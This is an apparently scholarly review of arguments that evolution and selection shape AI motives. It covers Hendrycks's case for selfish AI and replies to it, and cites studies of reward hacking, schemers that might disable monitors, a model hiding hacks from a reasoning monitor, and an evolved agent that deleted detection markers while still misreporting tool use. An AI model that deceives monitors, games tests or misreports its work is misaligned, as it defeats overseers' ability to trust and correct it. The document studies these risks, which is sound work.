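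Byrnes predicted that engineers probably wouldn't build AGI through a process like evolution, in which an automated search does most of the design work, including designing the learning method, and produces something people don't understand. He argued that automated search suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated for anyone to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning methods, by contrast, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so trying out millions of them would take a great deal of computing time. They also rest on fairly simple principles that people can discover, and people had invented every well-known learning method up to then.

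Later language models fit this account only partly. People did invent the training methods, but Byrnes also expected AGI to need continual updating while it works, as a brain does, and doubted that the kind of learning GPT-3 did with fixed weights would be enough. Today's models generally keep their weights fixed while they work and still pick up new facts and methods from the text they are given.

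Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, made a related argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve in many fields at once, while the methods that kept its behaviour acceptable stop working. Those who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew very rapidly on an evolutionary timescale.

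Pope explains the human case by the difference in speed between genetic evolution and the learning that happens within each lifetime. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for twenty years, it takes about 1.2 billion learning steps while genes take one. In most species, nearly all that learning is lost at death. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one ten-thousandth of it survived each generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers can't get a comparable speedup by saving learning that would otherwise be lost, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived ones. Pope does think AI progress could become very fast for other reasons, such as AI systems contributing to AI research.

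### The argument from contraception

For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants. It produced people who want sex, food, company and often children, but hardly anyone who wants to spread as many copies of their genes as possible. As long as sex reliably led to babies, the difference had little effect. Then people invented effective contraception, and vast numbers now use it.

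Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw a warning from this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers may train an AI system to behave helpfully and end up with one that has different aims, and that behaved helpfully only because doing so served those aims during training. If the system then gained new options, as people did when technology gave them contraception, its behaviour could depart from anything its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die if such a system is also much more capable than people.

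*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post, objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals for humans to betray. The post accepts that one can repair the argument by treating evolution as a loss function. The repaired argument is that humans don't try to minimize this function, so AI systems won't try to minimize theirs. This version generalizes from one example, and its strength depends heavily on how similar evolution is to AI training.

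Pope denies that evolution and neural network training are alike in the way that matters. In machine learning, the worry is that a system trained in one setting will act differently when released into another. But brains learn throughout life, so modern people grew up in the modern world and learned from its rewards. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs with similar starting code. It is no surprise that they turned out differently, and we can learn little from this about how a single trained system will behave after release.

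He also argues that evolution could not have produced people who value genetic fitness for its own sake. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept, so people couldn't vary in how much they cared about it, and selection had no such variation to act on. Language models, by contrast, train on text that discusses at length what developers want from AI, so they at least have a concept of it that training can build on.

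These replies defeat the argument as a forecast. The human case doesn't show that trained systems will often acquire aims that conflict with their training. But Pope goes further and concludes that anyone who understands why evolution had the results it did, and sees that those causes are absent from AI development, has no reason to mention evolution at all. That seems too strong, because one of the causes is present. Genes give people a liking for sweet tastes, which was useful when sweet things were mostly ripe fruit. If engineers take evolution's place, as Byrnes says, they write the equivalent of that liking when they decide what to reward, and they too can only reward things that correlate with what they want. Byrnes himself thinks that getting an AI system's motives right involves very difficult problems, whichever analogy holds.

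Comparing training to lifetime learning doesn't remove the worry either. By Pope's own account, people don't just pursue whatever activates the reward circuits in their brains. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless bliss but killed a relative. So a learner's aims can differ from its reward even in lifetime learning, the comparison Pope prefers, though most of us are glad of this particular difference.

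The argument still supports the possibility that selecting systems by their behaviour could produce one that behaves as required for reasons of its own, and that those reasons may affect what it does when circumstances change. Finding out how often this happens in AI requires studying training rather than biology.

### Many motives, one behaviour

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe how training could act as selection without relying on biology. Their unit of selection is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI system that influences its actions. For example, one pattern in a cleaning robot might make it grab trash whenever trash is near the centre of its view. A pattern has more influence the more the system's actions would change without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind highly rewarded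 actions, so training favours patterns that lead to behaviour that gets them strengthened.

In this usage, a pattern is a motivation if it favours actions expected to bring about some result. The term summarizes behaviour and does not imply that anything inside the system resembles a human wish.

Suppose a coding model trains on a problem with ten automatic tests, one of which contains a mistake and accepts only a wrong answer. A model that aims to write correct code passes nine. Three other kinds of model could pass all ten:

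- A fitness-seeker aims at the score itself, or at something close to it, such as remaining in use.
- A schemer has a long-term aim that needs power or resources, and gets high scores so that developers will release it.
- A kludge has a collection of narrower habits, among them matching whatever a test seems to expect.

These three models get the same score in training, and the model the developers wanted gets a lower one. After release, though, the three may behave differently. The schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it. The fitness-seeker would probably keep pursuing whatever resembles a score, which Mallen and Shlegeris consider a somewhat more controllable problem. The kludge might carry on much as before, depending on its habits. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), applies this to the cheating that developers already observe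 in their models. The cheating looks the same whether it comes from a general pursuit of reward or from a bundle of habits that training happened to reward, but only the general pursuit is likely to lead to inventive new ways of getting reward as models become more capable.

If several motives fit equally well, something else has to decide between them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to starting odds, which training then updates. Many possible long-term aims could produce a schemer, which raises the odds of getting one. But a schemer has to work out each time that a good score serves its aim, and training may favour quicker routes to the same answer. Habits are quicker still, but they fail on unfamiliar problems. The forum post *Physics of RL* (2026) examines this last point with a simple mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail, and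 with enough variety it can do so even if it starts out very rare.

That result comes from a toy model, and real training may stop well short of it. Mallen and Shlegeris expect current models to stay fairly close to what they learned from text before reinforcement learning began. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers found evidence for this in Gemini models. They took a version that had learned only from text and trained it on Gemini's set of example answers. To their surprise, most of the traits that matter for safety seemed to come from the text and examples together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. They caution that other model families and future versions of Gemini may differ.

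Developers also test a model after training and can reject it, which adds a round of selection with different incentives. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts, which reveals its motive. A schemer that understands the situation declines, because developers would not release it if it accepted. Such tests therefore remove some unwanted motives but not scheming, the one that most worries safety researchers, unless developers have other ways to detect it.

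The model leaves out a lot. The follow-up post says reflection, meaning a system's own reasoning about what to aim for, might be the main source of its motives. It also predicts that AI systems will influence one another through shared memory and messages, much as human culture shapes what people want. Early accidents in training may matter too. If training penalizes an AI system's first clumsy attempts at a trick, the system may never discover a subtler version that would have been rewarded.

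The debate about which motives training favours has so far been mostly verbal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, attempts to make it quantitative. Its method, trait selection decomposition, measures how much each pressure during reinforcement learning contributes to making a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups.

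### A penalty on the wrong thing

Google ran into a small example of selection by behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which is getting a high score through an unintended shortcut. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to this written reasoning by mistake.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone reading only the reasoning might therefore have thought the penalty was working.

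The behavioural selection model can explain this. A model can solve a problem properly, take a shortcut and write about it, or take the shortcut silently. The penalty lowered the score only for shortcuts that the model wrote about. Solving the problem properly would also have avoided the penalty, but it is harder, and the silent shortcut still earned the reward. This explanation doesn't require the model to have intended to deceive.

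Google compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the decline in the first. The first run was small and not part of any production model. Even at its end, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, so the 61 percent fall in hacking-related vocabulary overstates how much it concealed.

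Penalizing shortcuts has a similar weakness if the monitor that looks for them makes systematic mistakes. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Cloud (2026) trained models with 135 million to 8 billion weights in settings where such penalties led them to hack in ways the monitor missed. The proposed remedy, GRAFT, lets the model learn from suspicious answers without penalty but confines the resulting changes to an extra set of weights, which engineers then remove. This reduced or stopped the hacking, and the models kept their improvement on the intended tasks. Because the monitor didn't affect the reward, hiding a hack from it earned no extra reward. A breeder who only chooses which animals to mate can't do anything like this, because GRAFT depends on controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns.

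### When engineers do run evolution

Some methods in computing are evolution by Lewontin's definition. The best known is the genetic algorithm, which the American computer scientist John Holland developed and set out in a 1975 book. An engineer describes each candidate design as a string of symbols, which for an antenna might give the length and angle of each piece of wire. The program creates a population of random strings, scores the designs, and picks parents, favoring high scorers. It makes offspring by joining part of one parent's string to part of another's and changing a few symbols at random. Then it scores the offspring and repeats the cycle. In 2006, NASA flew three small satellites whose antennas, designed by artificial evolution, looked like bent paper clips.

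A genetic algorithm resembles breeding more than natural selection because the engineer writes the scoring rule. Only a few experiments use no score, such as Tierra, a computer simulation from the early 1990s in which programs copied themselves and competed for space.

Evolutionary methods are useful where there is no slope to calculate, but they work poorly on large networks because most random changes to a billion weights achieve almost nothing. One way around this is to combine the results of many mutations. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI made many copies of a network, added random noise to each copy's weights and scored the copies. They then moved the original weights towards the average of the noise, counting the noise from high-scoring copies more heavily. This "evolution strategy" trained networks to play video games and control simulated robots about as well as some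 standard reinforcement learning methods. It uses its population mainly to estimate a slope, so it falls in the middle of Frank's range.

Computer code poses a different problem, because a program can't be moved one percent of the way towards a better one, and random edits usually break it. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, addresses this by having a language model write the mutations. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier idea of a Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

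Their system evolves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions. The language model never changes. The search begins with one simple agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent examines records of its own failures on coding problems and proposes an improvement to its program.
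3. It edits a copy of that program to make the change, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding problems, and joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from public projects, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and they now produced several solutions and chose among them. The language model stayed the same, so all of the gain came from the program around it.

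Two comparisons helped show why the method worked. Results were worse when the original agent made every modification, so that improved agents never got to improve others, and when the system kept only the latest version instead of an archive. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, and a search that always discarded the weaker version would have lost that lineage.

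All three of Lewontin's conditions hold here. The agents vary, some leave more offspring than others, and each child inherits its parent's program except for the edit. The variation is directed, since each edit is meant to fix an observed failure, but directed edits can exploit a faulty score just as random ones can. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked for agents that would stop falsely reporting that they had used a tool. The researchers detected these false reports using special markers in the agents' records. One agent earned a perfect score by deleting the code that produced the markers, but it continued to make false reports.

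## Why might selection defeat the designers' intentions?

The agent that deleted its markers beat one test in one laboratory, and the researchers noticed. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, argued that something similar could happen to AI development as a whole. Every developer might know what kind of system it wants, and the systems that spread furthest might still be ones that nobody wanted. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

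1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
3. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

The second premise allows for exceptions such as ants, but Hendrycks doesn't expect AI to be an exception. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument in the same steps and adds that AI systems might have no more reason to cooperate with people than people have to cooperate with gorillas.

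Hendrycks's conclusion is about populations of AI systems. He accepts that some developers may build safe systems, but he expects others to build less scrupulous systems that outcompete the safe ones.

### Why selection might dominate

Many developers build AI, so the systems vary, and a customer whom one developer refuses can go to another. A single company's intentions would shape every system if it discovered how to build human-level AI and sold it so cheaply that nobody else competed. Hendrycks considers this scenario highly improbable, and so far he has been right about the market.

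Competition also encourages people to hand over decisions. In one of his examples, a company has an AI write advertisements from detailed instructions, and staff check the results. After a year without corrections, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them and asks the AI for whole campaigns. Later it gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Managers choose each step, but a company that refuses bears costs that its rivals don't.

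Hendrycks also expects systems with looser constraints to win. If one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has all the options of the first, plus illegal ones it can hide. In TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, he makes the same point about businesses, arguing that where stealing trade secrets is very lucrative and hard to detect, a firm that steals them will most likely outperform one that doesn't.

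Whether an AI that is willing to break the law outcompetes one that isn't depends largely on how often breaches are detected. Suppose a breach earns $1 million and the fine is $20 million. If regulators catch 3 percent of breaches, the expected fine is $600,000, and the AI that breaks the law earns more on average. If they catch 10 percent, the expected fine is $2 million, and it earns less. Looser constraints can also put customers off. A bank might well pay more for an AI that can't break the law than for one that would break it discreetly.

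Hendrycks also gives speed as a reason. He imagines several AI generations passing within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. A generation now takes months, and reaching those speeds would require AI systems that modify themselves with little supervision. Faster generations would speed up selection without changing its direction, so they support the first premise but not the second.

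As historical evidence, lecture slides by Hendrycks (2024) describe how competition has eroded developers' control over AI systems. Developers moved from designing features by hand to letting systems learn them automatically, at first with human supervision and then without. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue followed in 1997, but they can't read a modern neural network in the same way. Presumably few customers wanted software that nobody understands, but the methods that performed best happened to be opaque. Opacity is therefore a correlated trait, one that spreads because it comes with another trait under selection. This is the strongest evidence Hendrycks offers that competition can produce something developers didn't want. However, it shows only that developers have lost understanding of their systems, which doesn't necessarily make those systems selfish.

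### Why altruism might fail

Hendrycks supports the second premise with examples from biology. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would not last long, because males carrying it would leave fewer offspring. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. Evolution has also produced animals that help one another, but Hendrycks argues that none of the known explanations for this would hold between AI systems and people.

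One explanation for why animals help others is reciprocity, in which an animal helps those that are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks thinks AI systems would help people for this reason only as long as people had something to offer. Similarly, people seldom cooperate with ravens, since ravens can do little for them in return.

Another is kin selection. The biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when

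*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the help costs the helper in offspring, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the help has to bring the sibling more than twice what it costs the helper. Hendrycks points out that people are much more closely related to cows than to any AI system. If kin selection operated among AI systems at all, he would expect it to make them favour each other.

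He also doubts that very intelligent systems would work out for themselves that they should treat people well. That would require moral truths that reasoning can discover, and those truths would have to be good for humans. The systems would also have to act on them, which people who know what is right often fail to do.

### The remedies

Hendrycks proposes several remedies and finds weaknesses in all of them. Developers could start by giving AI systems better objectives, but this is difficult. For example, an AI trained on a boat-racing game was supposed to finish the race, but it learned to score more by circling and hitting the same three targets, even though it crashed into other boats and caught fire. Hendrycks also suggests a "moral parliament" to avoid committing an AI to a single mistaken idea of what is good. If people thought utilitarianism 40 percent likely to be correct, and Kantian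 ethics and virtue ethics 30 percent each, the AI would simulate delegates in those proportions and do what they agreed on.

An AI system that behaves well in tests might not behave well afterwards. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Hendrycks therefore recommends tools for inspecting what happens inside a network. He also recommends an "artificial conscience", a separate module that screens an AI's possible actions and blocks the immoral ones.

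Hendrycks also wants AI systems and people to form a coalition to restrain any system that tries to dominate the others. He calls it a Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. The coalition would be useless against a system stronger than all its members combined, and catastrophic if its AI members turned on the humans. He wants governments to regulate AI as strictly as aviation, without waiting for disasters to learn from. He would withhold legal rights from AI systems for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to remove dangerous systems. He also urges companies and countries to cooperate to end the competitive pressure itself.

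Better objectives and artificial consciences act through the transmission term of the Price equation, because they change what developers build. If only careful developers use them, those developers' systems can improve while customers switch to other companies' systems. Regulation and agreements between companies can also change which systems spread, by making dangerous ones costly to sell or run. On Hendrycks's premises, regulation and agreements matter more, and no single developer can supply them.

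### Two meanings of "selfish"

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an evolutionary sense, to describe a system that tends to spread itself at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. According to his TIME essay, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has behaved selfishly in this sense.

A firm might buy a program that processes invoices and dismiss a clerk, and other firms might do the same. The program would then have spread at the clerks' expense, so it would be selfish in the evolutionary sense. A power loom that put weavers out of work was selfish in the same sense. Yet the program may report its own mistakes, stop when told to and let a newer version replace it.

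If the word has this meaning throughout, the argument is fairly easy to accept. Products that do people's work more cheaply tend to spread, so the most influential AI systems will probably displace a lot of people. That could be a serious problem, but one of wages and employment, and the firm can still switch the program off.

Hendrycks draws the stronger conclusion that the most influential systems will have no motivation to cooperate with people, and that people could lose control of their future. This conclusion requires the systems to be "selfish" in something like the everyday sense, pursuing their own interests against those of others. A selfish invoice program might hide its mistakes to get the firm to renew its licence, or tie itself into so many other systems that removing it would be too disruptive.

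Selection favours AI systems that pursue their own interests only if doing so helps them spread. Sometimes it might. Suppose two invoice programs make equally many mistakes, but one reports them and the other conceals them. A manager who compares the error reports will keep the program that conceals its mistakes. If an auditor compares the invoices with the payments instead, the firm will keep the one that reports them. Whether pursuing its own interests helps a system spread may therefore vary by market, and examples from animals such as lions and cuckoos can't settle the question for a particular market.

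Hendrycks says that selfishness need not involve seeking power or even self-preservation. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but her death protects relatives that carry the same genes, so he describes her as a selfish carrier of information. By that reasoning, a model that let its owner delete it to make room for a better descendant could also count as selfish, though most people would find its behaviour reassuring.

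Ramsey and Tao make a more radical objection in the title of their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous". Some of Hendrycks's own examples fit that view. He worries that very helpful AI could leave people enfeebled, much as many can barely find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps. A navigation app spreads because it works, without needing to trick anybody. It does harm because users choose it for today's journey and, over several years, lose the ability to navigate without it.

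Someone defending Hendrycks could drop the word "selfish" and argue only that selection favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is good for people. That claim would be easier to defend but would predict much less, because it leaves open whether the harm would be hostile AI, mass unemployment or a poor sense of direction.

### People choose first

The economist Tyler Cowen responded soon afterwards in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He asked why Hendrycks had publicly put the chance of doom above 80 percent without building a formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. One fact he wanted the model to include is that, at least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they were already doing when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Few people try to hire ruthless employees,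 so it isn't obvious that they would choose ruthless software.

Secondly, people can offer AI systems contracts that reward results, like those economists study for cases where an employer can't watch everything an employee does. Cowen suggested that such contracts might get the best possible work out of systems that don't mind risk, while systems that do mind it will shirk somewhat but often still do a fair amount. If systems shirk altogether, people might select against them by no longer investing in them.

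*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI is selected for being useful, which makes it submissive and flattering, and that nothing in this process would give it a desire to dominate. But pleasing people can also harm them, and the paper warns of chatbots that have confirmed users' delusions. Hendrycks had also predicted flattery, reasoning that people reward an AI for saying what they believe to be true, so it may learn to repeat their mistakes.

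The best reply to Cowen is that choice and contracts depend on people being able to judge the results. Customers can tell whether a picture looks good, but they may not be able to tell whether an AI has hidden a mistake or skipped a legal requirement. A contract that pays for apparent results would reward the AI for doing either. Choice and contracts also depend on people being able to withdraw their money or stop using the system.

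Hendrycks's broader reply is less convincing. He says that competition mostly determines which AIs people choose, so breeding an AI to be competitive is easily interpreted as natural selection. That definition makes the first premise almost certainly true, because nearly all commercial software would meet it. But it would also make Saxon merinos products of natural selection, since their breeders had rivals too, and the case for the second premise rests on animals that nobody bred. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that selection planned by people need not favour selfish traits, and Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) likewise argues that everything depends on the selection pressures.

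### A model of helpful AI

Researchers have since responded to Cowen's demand for mathematics, including Harris, who modeled AI systems that design their successors. Of these responses, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* best fits Cowen's point about human choice. It starts from Butler's suggestion that machines would probably treat people kindly because they would depend on people to exist.

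The model has two kinds of AI copy. Helpful copies use some of their resources to serve people, while self-directed copies use everything to make more copies. If helpful copies simply make humanity richer, selection doesn't favour them, because every lineage shares the benefit but only their own gives up resources to produce it. For selection to favour them, they need some advantage that their competitors don't get.

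In the model, that advantage comes from accidents. Copies in one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable many at once. People may then restore the copies that have been useful to them.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. In an ordinary generation, each self-directed copy leaves three copies and each helpful copy leaves two. One generation in ten, a failure hits the whole lineage. People restore all the helpful copies and none of the others. If a fraction *f* of the lineage is helpful, its average growth per generation, in logarithms, is

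0.9 log(3 − *f*) + 0.1 log *f*.

A lineage grows fastest when *f* is 0.3, by a factor of about 2.17 per generation. An entirely helpful lineage grows by a factor of about 1.87, and an entirely self-directed one dies out at the first failure. Selection therefore favours some helpfulness, even though no copy cares about people.

Now suppose that self-directed copies sometimes come back after a failure, either because people restore them by mistake or because they can restore themselves. Once their chance of coming back reaches 25 percent, the best value of *f* is zero. In the full model, selection likewise favours no helpfulness at all if people are too inaccurate in choosing what to restore, or if AI systems become too good at restoring themselves, with a threshold for each.

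People may also stop choosing carefully. Checking which systems have been helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits from the result, so each person has a reason to leave the checking to others. And selection may favour systems that are less helpful than humanity needs to survive.

Human choice could therefore reverse Hendrycks's conclusion, as Cowen argued, though the reversal might not last, as Hendrycks argued. We can't tell from the model which view describes the real world, because nobody has measured how accurately people reward helpful systems or how quickly AI is becoming less dependent on people.

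### Could cooperative groups win?

A different objection relies on group selection, the idea that selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Darwin thought that a tribe with many members ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. Similarly, groups of altruistic AI systems might outcompete groups of selfish ones if the altruists can identify each other.

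Suppose there are two groups of 100 AI systems. Every system benefits from the cooperators in its group, but cooperating puts a system at a disadvantage, so selfish members always multiply slightly faster than the cooperators in their group.

| Group | Cooperators before | Copies per cooperator | Copies per selfish system | Cooperators after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 192 of 244 (79%) |
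| B | 20 of 100 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 24 of 136 (18%) |
| Both | 100 of 200 (50%) | | | 216 of 380 (57%) |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the total, because the group with more of them grows much faster. If the groups stay as they are, selfish systems keep gaining within each one and eventually take over both. To prevent this, cooperators have to keep finding one another and forming new groups, which is why the objection requires that they can identify each other. Selfish systems would benefit from imitating whatever signal the cooperators use.

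Hendrycks accepts that AI systems may cooperate with each other, but he doubts that they would include people. For people to be included, a mixed group of people and AI systems would have to outperform a group of AI systems alone, and he expects that eventually it won't. Group selection can also worsen relations between groups. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and attack other troops. Hendrycks counts AI systems that are generous to each other but not to people as selfish.

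That answers the objection for a future in which AI systems can manage without people. At present, people supply the chips, electricity, money and legal permission that AI systems need, so a group without people would not last long. The Coevolution study also weakens his point about kinship. It finds that when people directly reward helpful systems, selection favours helping under a condition much like Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of the rewards in place of relatedness. AI systems don't have to be our relatives for selection to favour helping us, as long as the benefits of helping return mainly to the lineages that help.

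### What the argument still needs

To establish the stronger version of Hendrycks's conclusion, researchers would have to find AI systems that differ in some trait, such as concealing mistakes or resisting replacement, and show that their descendants inherit it. Evidence of opacity and job losses would not be enough, since an obedient system can also be opaque and replace workers.

Researchers would then have to show that systems that conceal mistakes are kept or copied more often because they do so. Capable systems might spread because of their ability and also happen to be better at concealment, so a fair test would compare systems of similar ability. It would also have to run long enough for customers to discover some of the concealed mistakes and react. Researchers can use simulated markets to test whether competition rewards such traits, but they choose in advance what the customers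 can see, which may decide the result.

The effect of selection also has to be larger than that of developers' corrections, as it was in the flattery example when engineers reduced flattery only slightly. Testing this would require developers to publish comparable measurements for successive models, and someone to combine them with figures on how widely people use each one.

Finally, the pressure would have to persist despite people's attempts to change it. A firm that finds its invoice program hiding mistakes can hire an auditor, which then gives programs that report their mistakes the advantage. Hendrycks's argument depends on cases in which firms know about the problem but keep the program anyway, because auditing costs too much, because their rivals don't do it, or because they can no longer manage without the program.

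## Are AI systems being domesticated?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think AI development as a whole works roughly like animal breeding. A firm that hires an auditor because its invoice program hides mistakes is acting much like a breeder who stops breeding from a dog that bites. In *The Selfish Machine* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), they accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions for evolution. But poodles also meet these conditions without having the traits that worry Hendrycks.

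Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks switches between two senses of "natural selection". He uses a broad sense that includes breeding to argue that AI will evolve, and a narrower sense that excludes it to argue that AI will become selfish. Like Godfrey-Smith, Hendrycks considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection unimportant to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that a population can evolve under either kind of selection, but they argue that which traits it evolves depends on the kind.

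### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

To make this more precise, they borrow an idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree and places each population in a "Darwinian space" with one axis for each feature that matters. Some populations are clear cases on every axis, and others are marginal. For example, most computer viruses copy themselves without mutating, and empires grow at different rates without having offspring in any clear sense.

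AI models are closer to the clear cases on some axes than on others.

| Axis | Clearest Darwinian case | AI models today |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with a few errors | Usually exact |
| Source of variation | Random mutation, mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small in many fine-tunes, large in new flagship models |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
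| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Its traits, and its owner's money and customers |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

The machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and proofreading and repair reduce this to at most about one in ten billion. The remaining errors supply evolution with new variants. Copying a model file usually produces no errors, so a population of copied models would stay the same until somebody altered one. Boudry and Friederich see a gap in Hendrycks's argument because he doesn't make clear whether AI's mutations will come mainly from copying errors or from designers.

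They also think selection weakens when developers borrow from one another, because a good idea can then spread without the lineage that produced it doing any better. That is true of lineages, but harmful traits could also spread among AI systems through borrowing. Bacteria take genes from unrelated bacteria in the same way, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that this lets them become resistant to antibiotics without waiting for the right mutation.

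Boudry and Friederich consider the most important axis to be how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct it by making variants on purpose or by choosing among variants, and the choosing matters more. For example, some plant breeders use radiation to cause random mutations, but they still get better crops because they keep only the plants they want.

This axis is also the only one that bears directly on selfishness. The others affect how quickly selection works and how complex its products can be. A population could be marginal on all the other axes and still evolve unpleasant traits if the people selecting its members wanted those traits or failed to notice them.

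### What the breeders want

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only partly, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is thoroughly domesticated by this standard. People decided which models to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself.

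Breeders selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and owners often killed dogs that attacked people or stopped them from breeding. This selection was as harsh as anything in the wild, but it produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to weed out AI systems that seem deceitful or hungry for power, which would put those systems at a disadvantage.

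Some developers have written down what they are breeding for. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganized the document around five values and made one of them, faithfulness to human intent, the foundation. Its models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. This is about as far from selfishness as a breeding goal could be. But the models may not meet it, and checking is hard because OpenAI has to infer faithfulness from what a model does, whereas the Saxon breeders could look at the wool.

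Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication does not guarantee safety. People bred the American Bully XL, a dog that can seriously injure even its owner. If an army selects AI systems for their ability to kill, those systems will be both domesticated and lethal.

Competition between companies need not undo the domestication of AI systems. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, thanks to better engineering, regulation and passengers who care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, although critics once predicted that rival suppliers would build ever cheaper and more dangerous reactors.

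These cases show that a harsh market can select for safety. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a plane crash is obvious, while a firm may never learn that its AI skipped a legal requirement. Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list its ways of failing as they can for a reactor, and even its makers don't understand how it works inside. They accept that both differences could make AI harder to regulate, but deny that either would favour selfish systems. They argue that wide use also means that more people test AI and select it by more criteria. That helps only if some of those people can recognize selfishness.

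### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper is a warning about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Its abstract, which The Living Library reprints, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes.

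The breeder scenario corresponds to domestication, and the ecosystem scenario to what Boudry and Friederich call going feral, when AI systems reproduce without human supervision. Tierra, the simulation of self-copying programs, is a small ecosystem of this kind. Parasites appeared there without anyone selecting for them. These were programs too short to copy themselves, which ran their neighbours' copying code instead. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry hold that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

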